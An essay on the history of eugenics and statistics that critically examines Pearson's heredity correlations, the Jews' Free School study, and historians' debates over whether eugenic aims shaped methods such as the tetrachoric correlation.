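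In *Nature and Nurture* (Pearson, 1910), Pearson explained correlation to a lay audience with an example. Suppose someone draws 100 cards and counts the hearts. For 50 of the draws, he takes a yellow ball for every heart. For the other 50, he ignores the cards and draws balls at random from a bag in which yellow is as common as hearts are in the pack. Over many rounds, the number of hearts and the number of yellow balls will correlate at 50/100, or 0.5. The coefficient is the share of the causes that the two totals have in common.

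In the card game, the player knows what the common part is because he arranged it. Pearson said that a father and son share the "germ-plasm", his term for the hereditary material. But brothers also share a home, and in this study they could share a teacher too. Three invented cases show how little can be learned from the coefficient about the mix of these influences. Each row divides the differences between children's grades into four sources. Siblings are assumed to share half of the inherited part on average, all of the part due to the home, all of the part due to the teacher's opinion of the family, and none of the rest.

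| Inherited | Home | Teacher's opinion of the family | Particular to each child | Sibling correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 0.50 |

Pearson had an answer to this, which he repeated to undergraduates in a 1911 lecture, *The Academic Aspect of the Science of National Eugenics*, summarised by the Legacies of Eugenics project. He argued that siblings resemble each other as closely in temper as in head length. A good home has little effect on head length, so if homes strongly affected temper, one would expect a higher correlation for temper. It would be a strange coincidence, he reasoned, if a different mixture of causes produced the same correlation for every trait.

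This is his best argument, but it depends on the teachers having graded temper as exactly as one can measure a head, which they can't have done. Suppose that two teachers' grades for the same children correlated at only 0.7. If the true correlation between brothers was 0.5, their grades should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, because the random part of one boy's grade is unrelated to his brother's grade. For the grades to correlate at 0.5, either brothers must resemble each other more in temper than in head length, or something else, such as the teacher's opinion of the family, must have made their grades more alike. Equal coefficients for an exact measure and a rough one are therefore evidence against equal inheritance.

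The figure of a half was not entirely secure for physical traits either. Yule's re-estimate showed that Pearson's figure for brothers' eye colour depended on assuming a hidden, normally distributed quantity behind the colour categories. Teachers' grades are also categories, so Pearson needed the same assumption to turn them into correlations comparable with those for height.

The policy conclusions went further. In the newspaper's account of the lecture, ability and probity were "bred and not created", and education was of little use unless the stock was intelligent. Galton, in *The Foundation of Eugenics*, quoted Pearson as saying that the mentally better stock was no longer reproducing at its old rate, and that no scheme of education could raise hereditary weakness to the level of hereditary strength. Forms about pairs of schoolchildren contain no information about how birth rates had changed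 over fifty or a hundred years, or about what better schooling could do. If a reform raised every child's ability by ten units, the correlation between brothers would still be 0.5, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation.

### Nature against nurture in 1910

Pearson knew how easily a correlation can mislead. In the 1910 lecture, an address to the Social and Political Education League, he asked his audience to suppose that more children die when their mothers drink. In his example, mothers who drink are also more likely to go out to work, and they do so because their husbands earn low wages, often in unhealthy trades that attract men of poor physique. So the deaths might come from the drink, the mother's absence, lack of food and space, or the father's constitution. Pearson said that separating these causes would take an analysis as complex as anything in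 physics.

Later in the same lecture, Pearson said that a single number between 0 and 1 could now express "the intensity of causal relationship" between any two quantities. He then set out two tables. The first gave the resemblance between relatives, as a measure of nature. The Legacies of Eugenics project puts the average at about 0.50 to 0.52. The second, which he headed "Strength of Nurture", listed about fifty correlations between children's characteristics and conditions such as overcrowding, wages and parents' drinking. They ranged from −0.16 to +0.24 and averaged +0.03. Pearson thought it "quite safe" to say that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity, and quite possibly less than a tenth.

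The two tables measure different things. A correlation between siblings reflects everything they share, including their home, their parents' wages and the number of rooms they live in. Each correlation in the nurture table reflects only one such condition. Pearson was therefore comparing a total that was partly environmental with single environmental conditions.

Averaging the separate correlations between many conditions and a child's health doesn't show how much those conditions account for together. A condition that correlates with health at 0.10 accounts for 0.10 squared, or 1 percent, of the differences in health between children. Fifty such conditions, if they were independent, would account for half of the differences, as much as everything siblings share when their health correlates at 0.5. Real conditions overlap, since crowded homes are usually also poor, so fifty of them would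 account for less.

The range of homes matters as well. If every family in a study is poor, poverty can't explain why some of the children are healthier than others. Pearson praised the data that charities had gathered in Liverpool, Manchester, Birmingham and above all Edinburgh, and charities mostly visit the poor. Suppose home conditions correlate at 0.50 with health across the country, but a survey covers a district where homes vary only three-tenths as much as they do nationally. Within that district the correlation falls to about 0.17. If rough measurements reduce it by a further third, it falls to 0.11. Some of the measurements were certainly rough, since investigators had to rate things like the "moral state" of parents and the economic condition of a home.

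Pearson understood the problem of range and corrected for it when he studied heredity. His colleague Edgar Schuster had compared the degree classes of fathers and sons at Oxford. In his 1907 lecture, Pearson said the results came "singularly close" to those for physical traits if one allowed for Oxford having already selected its students for intelligence. He was right to make the allowance, which raises the coefficient. The 1910 lecture mentions no such allowance for the environmental figures.

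The average of +0.03 also depends on what Pearson put in the list. Nearly twenty of the entries concern eyesight or eye disease, where one might not expect wages or overcrowding to have much effect. Others relate a child's mental capacity to the child's own weight, height, teeth, glands or tonsils, not to anything in the environment. Had Pearson listed fewer entries on eyesight and more on infant deaths or infectious disease, the average would probably have been different, though nobody can say by how much without the data. He conceded that someone might yet discover conditions with a larger effect.

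### Keynes on drinking parents

Several of the entries came from a study of parental drinking that Ethel Elderton, a researcher at the Galton Laboratory, published with Pearson's help in 1910. They found that the children of drinkers were about as healthy and intelligent as other children. This result was unwelcome to the temperance movement and to the many eugenists who thought alcohol damaged the hereditary stock, so it is hard to attribute it to wishful thinking about eugenics in general. But it did suit Pearson's view that the environment matters little.

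John Maynard Keynes, then a young economist at Cambridge, reviewed the study that year in the journal of the Royal Statistical Society and objected to its comparison group. The main sample came from a poor district of Edinburgh, where drinkers and sober men earned nearly the same wages. Drinking usually lowers a man's earnings, so a sober man who earned no more than his drinking neighbours probably had some other handicap. Comparing the two groups within such a district means comparing drinkers with unusually disadvantaged abstainers, and it leaves out the families who stayed sober and moved somewhere better. Pearson replied that his critics had brought no figures of their own.

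Delzell and Poliak (2012), in *Karl Pearson and Eugenics*, view this study more favorably, based on an account by the historian Stephen Stigler. They credit Pearson with taking care that the data were representative and that nobody had collected them to settle the question of drink. That is a safeguard against slanted records, but it doesn't answer Keynes's objection, because families sort themselves into districts whatever the investigator intends.

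### Hogben on dividing nature from nurture

Pearson assumed that the question had a numerical answer. He asked how anyone could form a policy without knowing whether 1 percent or 90 percent of an evil was due to nurture. He compared the problem to a plumb line, whose position depends partly on gravity and partly on the earth's rotation. A physicist can calculate each contribution and add them up.

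The biologist Lancelot Hogben denied that heredity and environment have to work like that. *The Statistical Cloud of Race* (Woodard, 2025) describes how he argued this in the early 1930s, mainly against Fisher, while working at the London School of Economics. Hogben had earlier worked on fruit flies exposed to heat at different stages of growth. A gene's effect could depend on the environment and on when during development the environment changed, so he thought it was a mistake to treat genes as independent causes whose effects could be measured without considering the environment.

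No single percentage describes how much of the variation in scores on a test is due to heredity, because the percentage depends on the homes the children come from. Suppose two kinds of children differ in heredity. In poor homes, the first kind scores 80 on a test and the second scores 100, while in good homes both score 110. In a town with only poor homes, all the differences in score are hereditary, but in a town with only good homes, there are no differences to explain.

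Geneticists now use the word heritability for the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have a heritability near zero. Woodard gives the example of how many fingers a person has. Genes are the reason people have ten fingers, but people who have fewer have usually had an accident. A trait with high heritability can also respond to a new environment.

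Despite Hogben's objection, such a percentage can describe one population at one time quite well if the effects of genes and surroundings roughly add together. But Pearson wanted to know what would happen if the nation spent more on schools and sanitation, and a percentage calculated under the old conditions can't be used to predict that. Historians generally say Hogben lost the argument in his own day, because biologists built their synthesis of Darwin and Mendel largely on Fisher's methods.

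### The children of the Jews' Free School

Around 1910 the Galton Laboratory also began to examine children at the Jews' Free School in the East End of London. Many of their families had fled persecution in Russia and Poland. Pearson and his colleague Margaret Moul began publishing the results in 1925 in his new journal, *Annals of Eugenics*. They wanted to know whether Britain, which they considered overcrowded, should keep admitting such families, and whether race itself might be a criterion for admission.

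Delzell and Poliak, both statisticians, examined the first two parts of the study in detail. The sample was about 600 boys and nearly as many girls, all from one school, and Pearson and Moul called the children "a fair random sample of the population". The laboratory didn't examine any non-Jewish children for comparison. Pearson and Moul instead used figures that other investigators had collected elsewhere, some of them five to ten years apart from their own, and often left out the sample sizes. They didn't mention that many of the children were probably siblings.

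The children's teachers graded their intelligence on a seven-step scale that Pearson had designed. He and Moul wrote that grades on this scale hardly varied with age, and that the scale was therefore "a measure of innate mental power, not of acquired knowledge". This conclusion doesn't follow, because if a teacher compares each child with others of the same age, the grades won't depend on age, whether ability comes from birth, home or knowing English.

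The grades also differed by sex, with teachers rating 53 percent of the boys but only 33 percent of the girls as "intelligent" or better. Boys and girls at the school came from the same community and often from the same families, so their ancestry can hardly have differed. Most likely, the teachers held girls to a different standard or the girls had received less encouragement. Either would make the grades a poor measure of the children's inborn ability.

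### How a table of 21 cells became a table of four

One of the first questions Pearson and Moul asked was whether literate parents had more intelligent children. If so, Britain could improve its immigrants by admitting only those who could read. This is their table for the 607 boys:

| Teacher's grade | Both parents literate | One parent literate | Neither parent literate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very able | 9 | 8 | 1 |
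| Capable | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Intelligent | 115 | 80 | 26 |
| Slow intelligent | 92 | 83 | 33 |
| Dull | 26 | 30 | 11 |
| Very dull | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Mentally defective | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Pearson and Moul calculated a measure of association from the full tables and found little. They then merged the four lowest grades into one class and the three highest into another, and put boys with one illiterate parent together with boys who had two. That left four counts:

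| Parents | Intelligent or better | Slow or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Both literate | 164 | 122 |
| One or both illiterate | 155 | 166 |

The corresponding counts for the girls were 94 and 169 where both parents were literate, and 90 and 206 where one or both were not. Pearson and Moul computed the tetrachoric correlation for each table. They judged that the girls' value could not be called definitely significant, but that the boys' value was most probably significant. They therefore concluded that the boys' result confirmed the girls'.

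Delzell and Poliak applied Pearson's own chi-squared test to the same counts. They found that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong about 3 times in 100 for the boys (p = 0.03) and about 21 times in 100 for the girls (p = 0.21). By the usual standard of 5 in 100, only the boys' counts give some evidence of a relation. Delzell and Poliak reproduced the tetrachoric correlation that Pearson and Moul printed for the boys but not the one for the girls, which they suspect is an error.

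The result depended on where Pearson and Moul divided the grades. The next table shows the chi-squared results for the boys' figures with the dividing line in three different places.

| Boys graded | Both parents literate | One or both illiterate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable or better | 17.1% | 15.3% | 0.53 |
| Intelligent or better | 57.3% | 48.3% | 0.03 |
| Slow intelligent or better | 89.5% | 84.4% | 0.06 |

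Only the line that Pearson and Moul drew gives a significant result. They had a respectable reason to draw it there, because splitting the boys nearly in half makes the best use of the data. But researchers who regroup their data after a disappointing first analysis are more likely to find a significant result by chance, and an ordinary p-value doesn't correct for that. Brothers also have the same parents, so the 607 boys provide fewer than 607 independent pieces of evidence about parental literacy, and the true p-values are higher than the ones above.

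Still, the relation was present before Pearson and Moul merged the cells. The share of boys graded intelligent or better falls from 57 percent with two literate parents to 50 percent with one and 44 percent with none. Scoring the grades from 1 to 7 and counting the illiterate parents gives an ordinary correlation of about 0.09 in the full table. Delzell and Poliak also object strongly to the idea that one sample could confirm another. "Confirms" was certainly too strong, but two weak results in the same direction are somewhat better evidence than either alone. The relation among the boys is probably real but very small.

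### Excluding immigrants on other grounds

Pearson and Moul agreed that the association was small, and conceded that admitting only literate immigrants would not appreciably improve the next generation. They wrote that because intelligence is strongly inherited, illiteracy must reflect the parents' lack of education and not a lack of intelligence. The premise that intelligence is strongly inherited comes from studies like that of 1903. Without it, the weak association has other explanations, such as that the grades measured ability poorly or that ability depends less on parents than Pearson supposed. Because Pearson and Moul assumed the premise when they interpreted their data, hardly any result could have counted against it.

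Despite this concession, they kept literacy as a test. They argued for judging it by the parents' generation, and asked whether an illiterate man could make a good citizen. That question is about citizenship, and a correlation with children's grades, whether high or low, would not have affected it.

Pearson and Moul treated tuberculosis in a similar way. The Jewish children had healthier neck glands than other children, which suggested some resistance to the disease. The physician William Feldman had published London death rates of 13.3 per 10,000 for Jews and 17.9 for non-Jews. Pearson and Moul objected that these figures might not allow for differences in age, and that the Jewish figures came only from Whitechapel, although their own conclusions about Jewish immigrants came from a single school. They then quoted higher rates for Jews in two Polish towns, 20.5 and 30.6, without giving the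 rates for non-Jews there.

Delzell and Poliak are right to see a double standard here. They are less convincing about another set of figures, from school medical reports, where they say the comparison might reverse if all the non-Jewish cases were active. In the printed table, 1.62 percent of the Jewish boys had active tuberculosis, while at most 0.74 percent of the non-Jewish boys had the disease in any form, so the Jewish rate would still be higher. But the difference doesn't establish much, because nobody knows whether the doctors used the same definitions.

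Pearson and Moul's final argument depended on a standard they set themselves. They had found the Jewish children worse dressed than other children, and they rated the immigrants' physique and habits as no better than the native average and probably a good deal worse, so they asked whether the immigrants' intelligence was "markedly superior" enough to make up for this. They found the Jewish boys about level with non-Jewish boys, but the girls had lower grades than non-Jewish girls. For both sexes together, they judged the immigrants "somewhat inferior physically and mentally to the native population" and argued against letting them in freely.

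The boys would have passed if the standard had been that immigrants should be about as intelligent as the natives. Their result depended on the choice between "as good as" and "markedly superior", which is a value judgement about what a country owes to people who want to live in it. The girls' result depended on both that choice and the teachers' standards.

*Statistical Prejudice*, a chapter on eugenics and the economists who accepted it, points to other choices that pushed in the same direction. Parents who spend little on clothes may be saving the money or spending it on education, and eugenists normally counted thrift as a sign of good stock. Pearson and Moul did not ask where the money went. They also set aside the possibility that the immigrants might produce another Spinoza or Einstein, arguing that no cattle breeder would buy a whole herd for one or two fine animals. Yet in 1901 Pearson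 had complained that Britain was running short of exceptional people. *Statistical Prejudice* accuses him of breaking his own rule against discarding extreme observations, which seems unfair, since he didn't remove any child from the averages. Its better point is that he considered only the middle of the distribution in this case, after earlier worrying about the top.

### Objections at the time

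Soon after Pearson presented the study at a Jewish literary conference in 1922, readers of *The Jewish Chronicle* found many of the faults that statisticians find today, so it can't be excused on the grounds that nobody knew better. One reader complained that the sample came from too small an area. Another, Samuel Dainow, questioned the use of intelligence scales with children who didn't speak English at home. L. G. Bowman, the headmaster who had let the laboratory into the school, said he had not known that the investigation concerned immigration policy. A rabbi, S. Levy, was careful not to accuse the investigators of prejudice against Jews, and suggested that they shared a general human weakness, the mind's tendency "to find what it seeks".

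Professional reviewers were more divided. Two American scientists, S. J. Holmes and E. A. Hooton, welcomed the new journal's mathematical approach, and Holmes defended Pearson against the charge of prejudice. But Moshe Brill of Ohio State University, who reviewed the research on Jewish intelligence in 1936, rejected the study because different teachers had made the ratings, nobody had shown that the scale was reliable or valid, and the two groups came from different social classes. Only 6 percent of the Jewish fathers had been born in Britain or naturalised, and about 72 percent did low-grade labour.

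### Results that eugenists did not expect

Eugenists did sometimes report findings that disappointed them. Galton had expected the fingerprints of black people to be more uniform than those of white people, but admitted that he couldn't find the difference. He also overlaid photographs of convicts, hoping to reveal a criminal face, but the villainous look disappeared when the faces were blended. He was less guarded with his composite portraits of Jewish schoolboys. Blended faces are far more open to interpretation than fingerprints, whose ridges can be counted. Galton saw in the boys a cold gaze that seemed to be pricing him. His collaborator Joseph Jacobs saw a dreamer in the same pictures, and a painter Jacobs consulted was reminded of the young Spinoza.

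The most direct test of Pearson and Moul's claims about intelligence came in 1927, when Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes compared Jewish and non-Jewish children who attended the same London schools and came from similar social backgrounds. They used a standardised test, so the results did not depend on a teacher's opinion. The Jewish children did better on many of the measures. Davies and Hughes then tried Pearson's own scale in these schools, and its results agreed with those of the standardised test.

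The scale could rank children within a school reasonably well. But Davies and Hughes concluded that teachers' grades don't carry over from one school to another, because each teacher's idea of an "intelligent" child depends on the children he or she knows. Pearson had argued in 1907 that a teacher comes close to an absolute standard. This evidence suggests that the standard was local, which invalidates the comparison between the Jews' Free School and schools elsewhere. Brill thought that many of Davies and Hughes's age groups were too small to generalise from, and that they had not ruled out a language handicap. But a language handicap would have lowered the Jewish children's scores.

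A larger American study gave a similar result. The JTA's *Nordic Superiority Theory Is Exploded by Facts Revealed in Scientific Test* reported that the psychologist Nathaniel Hirsch had tested 5,500 New England schoolchildren with foreign-born parents, and that the Polish Jews had the highest average, ahead of the Swedes and the English. This embarrassed people who had defended the American immigration laws by claiming that northern Europeans were more intelligent. The report said that if intellectual superiority was what mattered, the Polish Jews should be ranked first. But neither these average scores nor Pearson and Moul's grades prove that one group was born cleverer than another.

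## How to tell whether values shaped a statistical method

Pearson and Moul's comparison of Jewish and non-Jewish children was unfair whatever their motives. It is harder to say whether eugenics also influenced the formulas they used, because a formula can be mathematically correct even if nobody would have looked for it without a particular purpose. Historians have argued about this since the 1970s. Much of the argument concerns Pearson's tetrachoric correlation, which treats the categories in a two-by-two table as ranges of hidden, normally distributed quantities.

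### MacKenzie's argument

MacKenzie makes the fullest case for influence in his doctoral thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925* (1978), an article on Pearson and Yule from the same year, and his book *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981). He argues that eugenists wanted to know whether children inherit cleverness, because a plan to breed cleverer people can work only if they do. Pearson had measurements showing how closely relatives resemble each other in height, but for temper, ability and even eye colour he had only categories. To claim that children inherit temper as strongly as height, he needed a coefficient for categories that meant the same thing as a correlation between measurements.

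Pearson also wanted to make predictions. Galton had used a correlation to estimate men's height from the length of their forearms, and a eugenicist could forecast the next generation's ability in the same way if ability could also be measured on a scale. Yule's Q can't be used to make such a forecast. Pearson could make one only by assuming that a normally distributed quantity underlay the categories.

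Yule could follow all of this, but he wasn't committed to eugenics. He worked on various subjects, including poor relief and vaccination, and had no single theory connecting them. He wanted a formula that described a table of counts, and he could accept several because he didn't need all his results on the same scale.

MacKenzie then tried to explain why some people were drawn to eugenics. He saw it as the outlook of professional people, such as doctors and scientists, who owed their position to education rather than to land or capital. A theory that ranked people by inherited mental ability put them near the top. This is the weakest step in his argument, but the earlier steps don't depend on it. Yule was a professional too, and one can nearly always find some difference in two people's backgrounds to explain a disagreement.

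An exchange with a critic is good evidence that Pearson relied on a common scale. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) found no real correlation between schoolchildren's intelligence and the size of their heads. A critic who believed in such a correlation said that the head measurements must be worthless. Lee, Lewenz and Pearson replied that the head measurements of brothers correlated highly, and about as highly as brothers' intelligence did. The comparison with intelligence makes sense only if a coefficient calculated from teachers' grades means the same as one calculated from head measurements. The study also shows that Pearson's group could report a result that disappointed believers in inborn differences.

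### What the Eugenics Laboratory did all day

In *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, Magnello (1999) replied that MacKenzie and others had treated Pearson's laboratories as one enterprise when the laboratories did different work. Pearson had warned Galton that his biometric methods were not what Galton wanted for eugenics. After a year as director, Pearson offered to step down and said that if both eugenics and biometry closed, he would happily turn to astronomy.

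According to Magnello, the Eugenics Laboratory relied mainly on two methods, neither of which involves a correlation coefficient. One was the family pedigree, a chart of who in a family had some condition or talent. Some charts covered up to 400 relatives. The staff had collected more than 500 pedigrees, on subjects from haemophilia to legal ability, by the time they began publishing them. The other method came from life insurance, and in 1910 W. Palin Elderton and Sidney Perry used it to calculate how many tuberculosis patients would have died after treatment if they had died at the same rate as other people their age. The actual number was about four times as high for patients treated at an early stage, and twice as high for those who seemed cured.

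Magnello argues that when the staff did calculate correlations, they chose the coefficient to suit the type of data, and eugenics played no part in the choice. They used the ordinary correlation for two measured quantities and another coefficient for a measurement paired with a two-way category. They used the tetrachoric correlation for continuous quantities divided into two categories, such as height into "tall" and "short", and phi for categories that were truly separate.

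This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks eugenics explains Pearson's statistics in general, since Weldon's crabs explain the chi-squared test much better. It is a weaker reply about the tetrachoric correlation, partly because Pearson published that coefficient in 1900 and took over the Eugenics Laboratory in 1907, so the laboratory's practices can't show why he devised it. He also didn't keep eugenics out of his other work. Clayton (2024), in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, points out that Pearson ended his 1904 *Biometrika* paper on siblings with a warning about the nation's failure to breed intelligence.

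The claim that the type of variable determined which coefficient Pearson used also doesn't explain how he decided which variables were true categories. Magnello gives vaccination as an example of a true two-way category, suitable for phi. But Pearson himself used vaccination as an example for the tetrachoric correlation in 1900, and Magnello lists vaccination and recovery under that coefficient a few pages later. Pearson and Yule disagreed about whether vaccination comes in degrees.

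In *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, Magnello stresses that Galton expected all data to follow the normal curve, while Pearson insisted that data could take many shapes. That is true, and it makes Pearson's tetrachoric correlation more puzzling. He had spent the 1890s showing that measurable quantities often weren't normal, yet this method assumed normality for quantities nobody could measure. Convenience is part of the explanation, since he had no comparably workable formula for two correlated quantities that weren't normal.

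### Whether the theory fits Fisher

Edwards objected for a different reason. He thought MacKenzie's social theory was unnecessary because "where it is successful it is obvious". Of course Galton's background influenced his thoughts, as everyone's does. Edwards noted that MacKenzie ended up claiming only a "match" between Pearson's beliefs and the interests of his class. MacKenzie also conceded that the explanation for what was new in Fisher's statistical theory "must, in general, be sought elsewhere".

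Edwards offers a rival account of how some of that theory arose. In 1916 Pearson, as editor, turned down a note by Fisher and invited him to defend an older method of estimation instead. Edwards thinks Fisher responded by working out how his own method, maximum likelihood, would behave in repeated samples from the same population. The result was a 1922 paper that introduced many of the ideas of modern statistics. If this is right, the quarrel explains more of the theory's content than eugenics does.

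Edwards's other explanation is that Fisher was "very, very clever". Cleverness may explain why Fisher succeeded where others failed, but not why he worked on the problems he did. Edwards also praises MacKenzie's chapter on Pearson and Yule for breaking new ground, and offers no alternative explanation of the tetrachoric correlation.

Later historians have tied Fisher more closely to eugenics than Edwards did. Andrade da Cruz and Waisse (2018), in *Ronald A. Fisher and the improvement of humankind*, argue that eugenics was the motive behind his scientific work, including several basic statistical concepts. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, call eugenics central to his science. As a student in 1911, Fisher said he had devoted himself almost entirely to biometry and Mendelism, the two lines of research most relevant to eugenics. During the First World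 War, the Eugenics Education Society paid him £100 a year and his train fares for about a quarter of his working time. He wrote part of his 1918 paper on the correlation between relatives in the Society's offices.

In that paper he showed that many genes acting together could produce the correlations Pearson had found, and he left little room for the environment. The historian Bernard Norton called the paper a "stunning contribution to eugenics". The paper also introduced the term "variance", which statistics students now learn. So eugenics helped to bring about an important piece of mathematics, but that doesn't mean the mathematics favours eugenics.

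A calculation Fisher published in 1924 helps to separate the two. He assumed that mental deficiency comes from a single recessive gene, so people have it only if they inherit the gene from both parents. He worked out that sterilising everyone with the condition would reduce its frequency by 17.4 percent in one generation and by over 40 percent in three. The Eugenics Society later distributed thousands of copies of the calculation.

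The same figures follow if 1 person in 100 has the condition and people marry without regard to it. One in ten copies of the gene is then the harmful version, since 1/10 × 1/10 is 1/100. If nobody with the condition has children, the share of harmful copies falls to 1 in 11 in the next generation, and the condition affects 1 person in 121, or 17.4 percent fewer. After three generations it affects 1 in 169, or 41 percent fewer.

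This algebra is correct, and an opponent of sterilisation could use it. The assumption that a single gene causes feeble-mindedness is doubtful. Pearson, who was just as committed to eugenics, thought that attempts to fit feeble-mindedness into Mendel's theory had "failed hopelessly", because there was no clear boundary between deficient and normal minds. Two eugenists therefore made opposite assumptions about the same condition, so we can't infer which model someone chose from his support for eugenics.

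### How statistics and eugenics separated

Louçã argues that eugenics launched modern statistics by linking different sciences, and that biology later helped statistics separate from eugenics. He calls statistics the "emancipated heir" of eugenics.

The later history of Galton's chair at UCL supports him. After Pearson and Fisher, the chair went in 1945 to Lionel Penrose, a psychiatrist and geneticist who had been attacking the scientific case for eugenics since the early 1930s. Penrose used statistics himself in his survey of patients at an institution in Colchester. If the methods themselves led to eugenic conclusions, he should have had trouble using them against eugenics.

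*Legal Equality, Gay Numbers and the (After?)Math of Eugenics*, an essay in *The Scholar & Feminist Online*, argues that researchers still use many techniques from the eugenic period without re-examining the assumptions behind them, and that governments still use statistics to decide which people belong to the nation. It also cites the sociologist Tukufu Zuberi, who agrees that statistics and eugenics have separated but thinks statistical genetics still encourages people to treat race as biological. These criticisms are mostly about categories and uses of statistics, and they are compatible with Louçã's account, because a government can misuse a method, such as averaging, that is not itself eugenic.

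### Five tests

The list below summarizes the points these historians' arguments depend on. None of them wrote a list of tests for telling influence from mere association.

1. A workable alternative was known at the time. If there was only one way to do a calculation, the aims of the person doing it can't explain why he did it that way.
2. The data and the mathematics left the choice open. Nobody needs to mention eugenics to explain why Pearson accepted a theorem.
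3. The choice changed an answer that mattered to somebody. Galton's assistant used the wrong factor for women's heights, and it made almost no difference.
4. People with other aims chose otherwise. This is the nearest thing historians have to a comparison group.
5. Contemporaries objected, on grounds then available. This guards against blaming people for not knowing what statisticians found out later.

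A method that passes all five was a real choice with consequences, and somebody's aims probably influenced it. Those aims may have been political, but a love of elegant mathematics or a favourite theory of evolution can influence a choice in the same way, so one still has to identify the aim.

### The tetrachoric correlation under the five tests

Pearson certainly had alternatives in Q and phi. People also objected early. Pearson's own check had raised doubts in 1900, and Yule's 1912 tests needed only tables that had been in print for years. Pearson's method spread anyway, and Yule's own textbook, *Theory of Statistics*, notes in its reading list that it "has since been largely used".

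Whether the data left the choice open depends on the trait. Four counts alone can't rule out Pearson's model, and for height there are measurements to support it. But continuing to use it for eye colour after Yule's tests looks more like a mistake than a free choice. Values may still have played a part, since people often hold on to mistakes that suit them.

To see how much the choice mattered, suppose a teacher has graded 600 pairs of brothers as above or below the middle in ability. Both boys are above in 200 pairs, both are below in 200, only the elder is above in 100, and only the younger is above in 100. Phi for this table is 0.33, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.50 and Q is 0.60. Brothers' heights correlate at about 0.5. The tetrachoric correlation let Pearson say that ability and height are inherited "with the same intensity", and that the figures "literally forced" him to say so.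 He could not have made that comparison directly with phi or Q.

The example also shows that Pearson did not choose whichever formula made heredity look strongest, because Q would have made it look stronger. The tetrachoric correlation instead gave him a number that matched the one for height, as MacKenzie's argument predicts.

It is uncertain whether a different coefficient would have changed Pearson's politics, or even his argument for them. Brothers may be alike because they share a home and a teacher, whichever coefficient is used to measure the likeness. Someone who overlooked this could have argued for eugenics from a phi of 0.33. The choice of coefficient clearly changed one conclusion, that all traits are inherited equally, and Pearson used that conclusion as his main answer to the objection about shared homes.

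It is also uncertain whether people who chose other methods did so because they had different aims. Yule is the main example, and he differed from Pearson in more than his view of eugenics. He distrusted assumptions he couldn't check, and the smallpox tables gave him practical reasons to want a measure that didn't depend on vaccination rates. People with no interest in eugenics have also found the tetrachoric correlation useful. Psychologists use it to analyse test questions marked right or wrong, and geneticists use the same idea of a hidden scale to study why diseases run in families.

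Pearson's early use of the coefficient on the coat colour of horses raises a similar doubt, because eugenic worries about birth rates didn't apply to horses. A biologist who wanted a general law of heredity would have needed a common scale just as much as a eugenist did, and Pearson was both. The evidence shows fairly clearly that he built the coefficient to compare inheritance across traits, but not whether he would have wanted to do so without eugenics. Eugenics better explains his next step, which was to apply the method to teachers' opinions of children's minds and draw conclusions about the national stock.

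### Judging a method by its origin

The genetic fallacy (named for "genesis", not genes) is the mistake of judging whether something is true or useful by where it came from. Rejecting the chi-squared test because Pearson held repugnant views would be an example. *Legal Equality* calls the word "regression" a linguistic marker of eugenic origins, which is fair as history, but the method would fit the same line to rainfall and crop data if it had another name.

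Scientists have often made this point in defence of statistics. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that Fisher's methods "hold up just fine" without his racism. *The ideologues* (2022), a post on Why Evolution Is True, responds more angrily to Clayton's article in Nautilus, accusing him of wanting scientists to abandon standard tests, and even bell curves, because racism has tainted them.

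In a later essay, Clayton claims that Galton, Pearson and Fisher deliberately made correlation easy to mistake for causation. One can assess this claim without committing the fallacy. Eugenists wanted to argue for untried policies, which requires knowledge of causes, but they had only observations. Clayton is persuasive about how they argued. Pearson wrote that science should only describe, and that force as a cause of motion was no better than a tree-god as a cause of growth. Yet he readily offered bad stock as a cause of crime or disease. Fisher found that women from large families tended to have large families themselves, and called this "unequivocal confirmation" of inheritance. He dismissed the influence of a mother's example by guessing that daughters were as likely to rebel against it as to follow it.

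But by the tests above, the ordinary correlation coefficient shows little sign of having been shaped by values. By Clayton's own account, Galton arrived at it after giving up a causal theory, when he noticed that regression works in both directions. People with other aims used it too. Weldon calculated correlations between the organs of shrimps, and Yule used correlations to study poor relief. Eugenists misused the coefficient when they drew conclusions from it, but they could have misused a different formula for association just as easily.

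A method's origin can still suggest which assumptions to check. Pearson wanted the resemblance between brothers to be about a half for every trait, so a sceptic with time to check only one assumption should check the one that produced that result. For eye colour, that was the assumption of a normal distribution, which failed when Yule checked it. Once someone has checked an assumption, Pearson's motives are no further evidence about whether it holds. When no check is possible, as when Galton read character into blended photographs of schoolboys, the observer's attitudes remain a good reason for doubt.

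A series of choices can be better evidence of an analyst's values than any single choice. If an analyst makes five decisions, each equally likely to favour either side, all five will favour the side he prefers only once in 32 times by chance. Pearson and Moul's decisions about tuberculosis, clothing and the standard for intelligence look suspicious for this reason. But the calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that nobody has picked out only the damaging ones.

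Edwards's story about Galton shows how easily such selection misleads. Galton reasoned that since judges were all men and came from families of five children on average, each must have had 2½ sisters and 1½ brothers. But a judge from such a family should have about two of each, because choosing a family for its famous son guarantees one boy and doesn't affect the sex of the other four children. Likewise, a historian who looks for eugenics in statistics will find it, so they also have to count the cases where it was absent.

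### The renamings of 2020

UCL removed Galton's and Pearson's names in June 2020 for both historical and recent reasons. Nautilus reports that officials learned in early 2018 that "race scientists" and neo-Nazis had been meeting at the college for four years under the name London Conference on Intelligence. The Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies also took Fisher's name off its award and lecture in 2020.

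Walter Bodmer, a geneticist and former student of Fisher's, and several other scientists defended him the following year in *Heredity*, the journal of the Genetics Society. They argued that his eugenic ideas didn't outweigh his enormous contributions to science. After the article drew protests, the society invited Aylward and colleagues to write an independent history. They reply that historians study Fisher's eugenics because he was a great scientist, and his example shows that eugenics wasn't confined to cranks. They also quote his 1948 reference for the Nazi geneticist von Verschuer, in which he said the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock".

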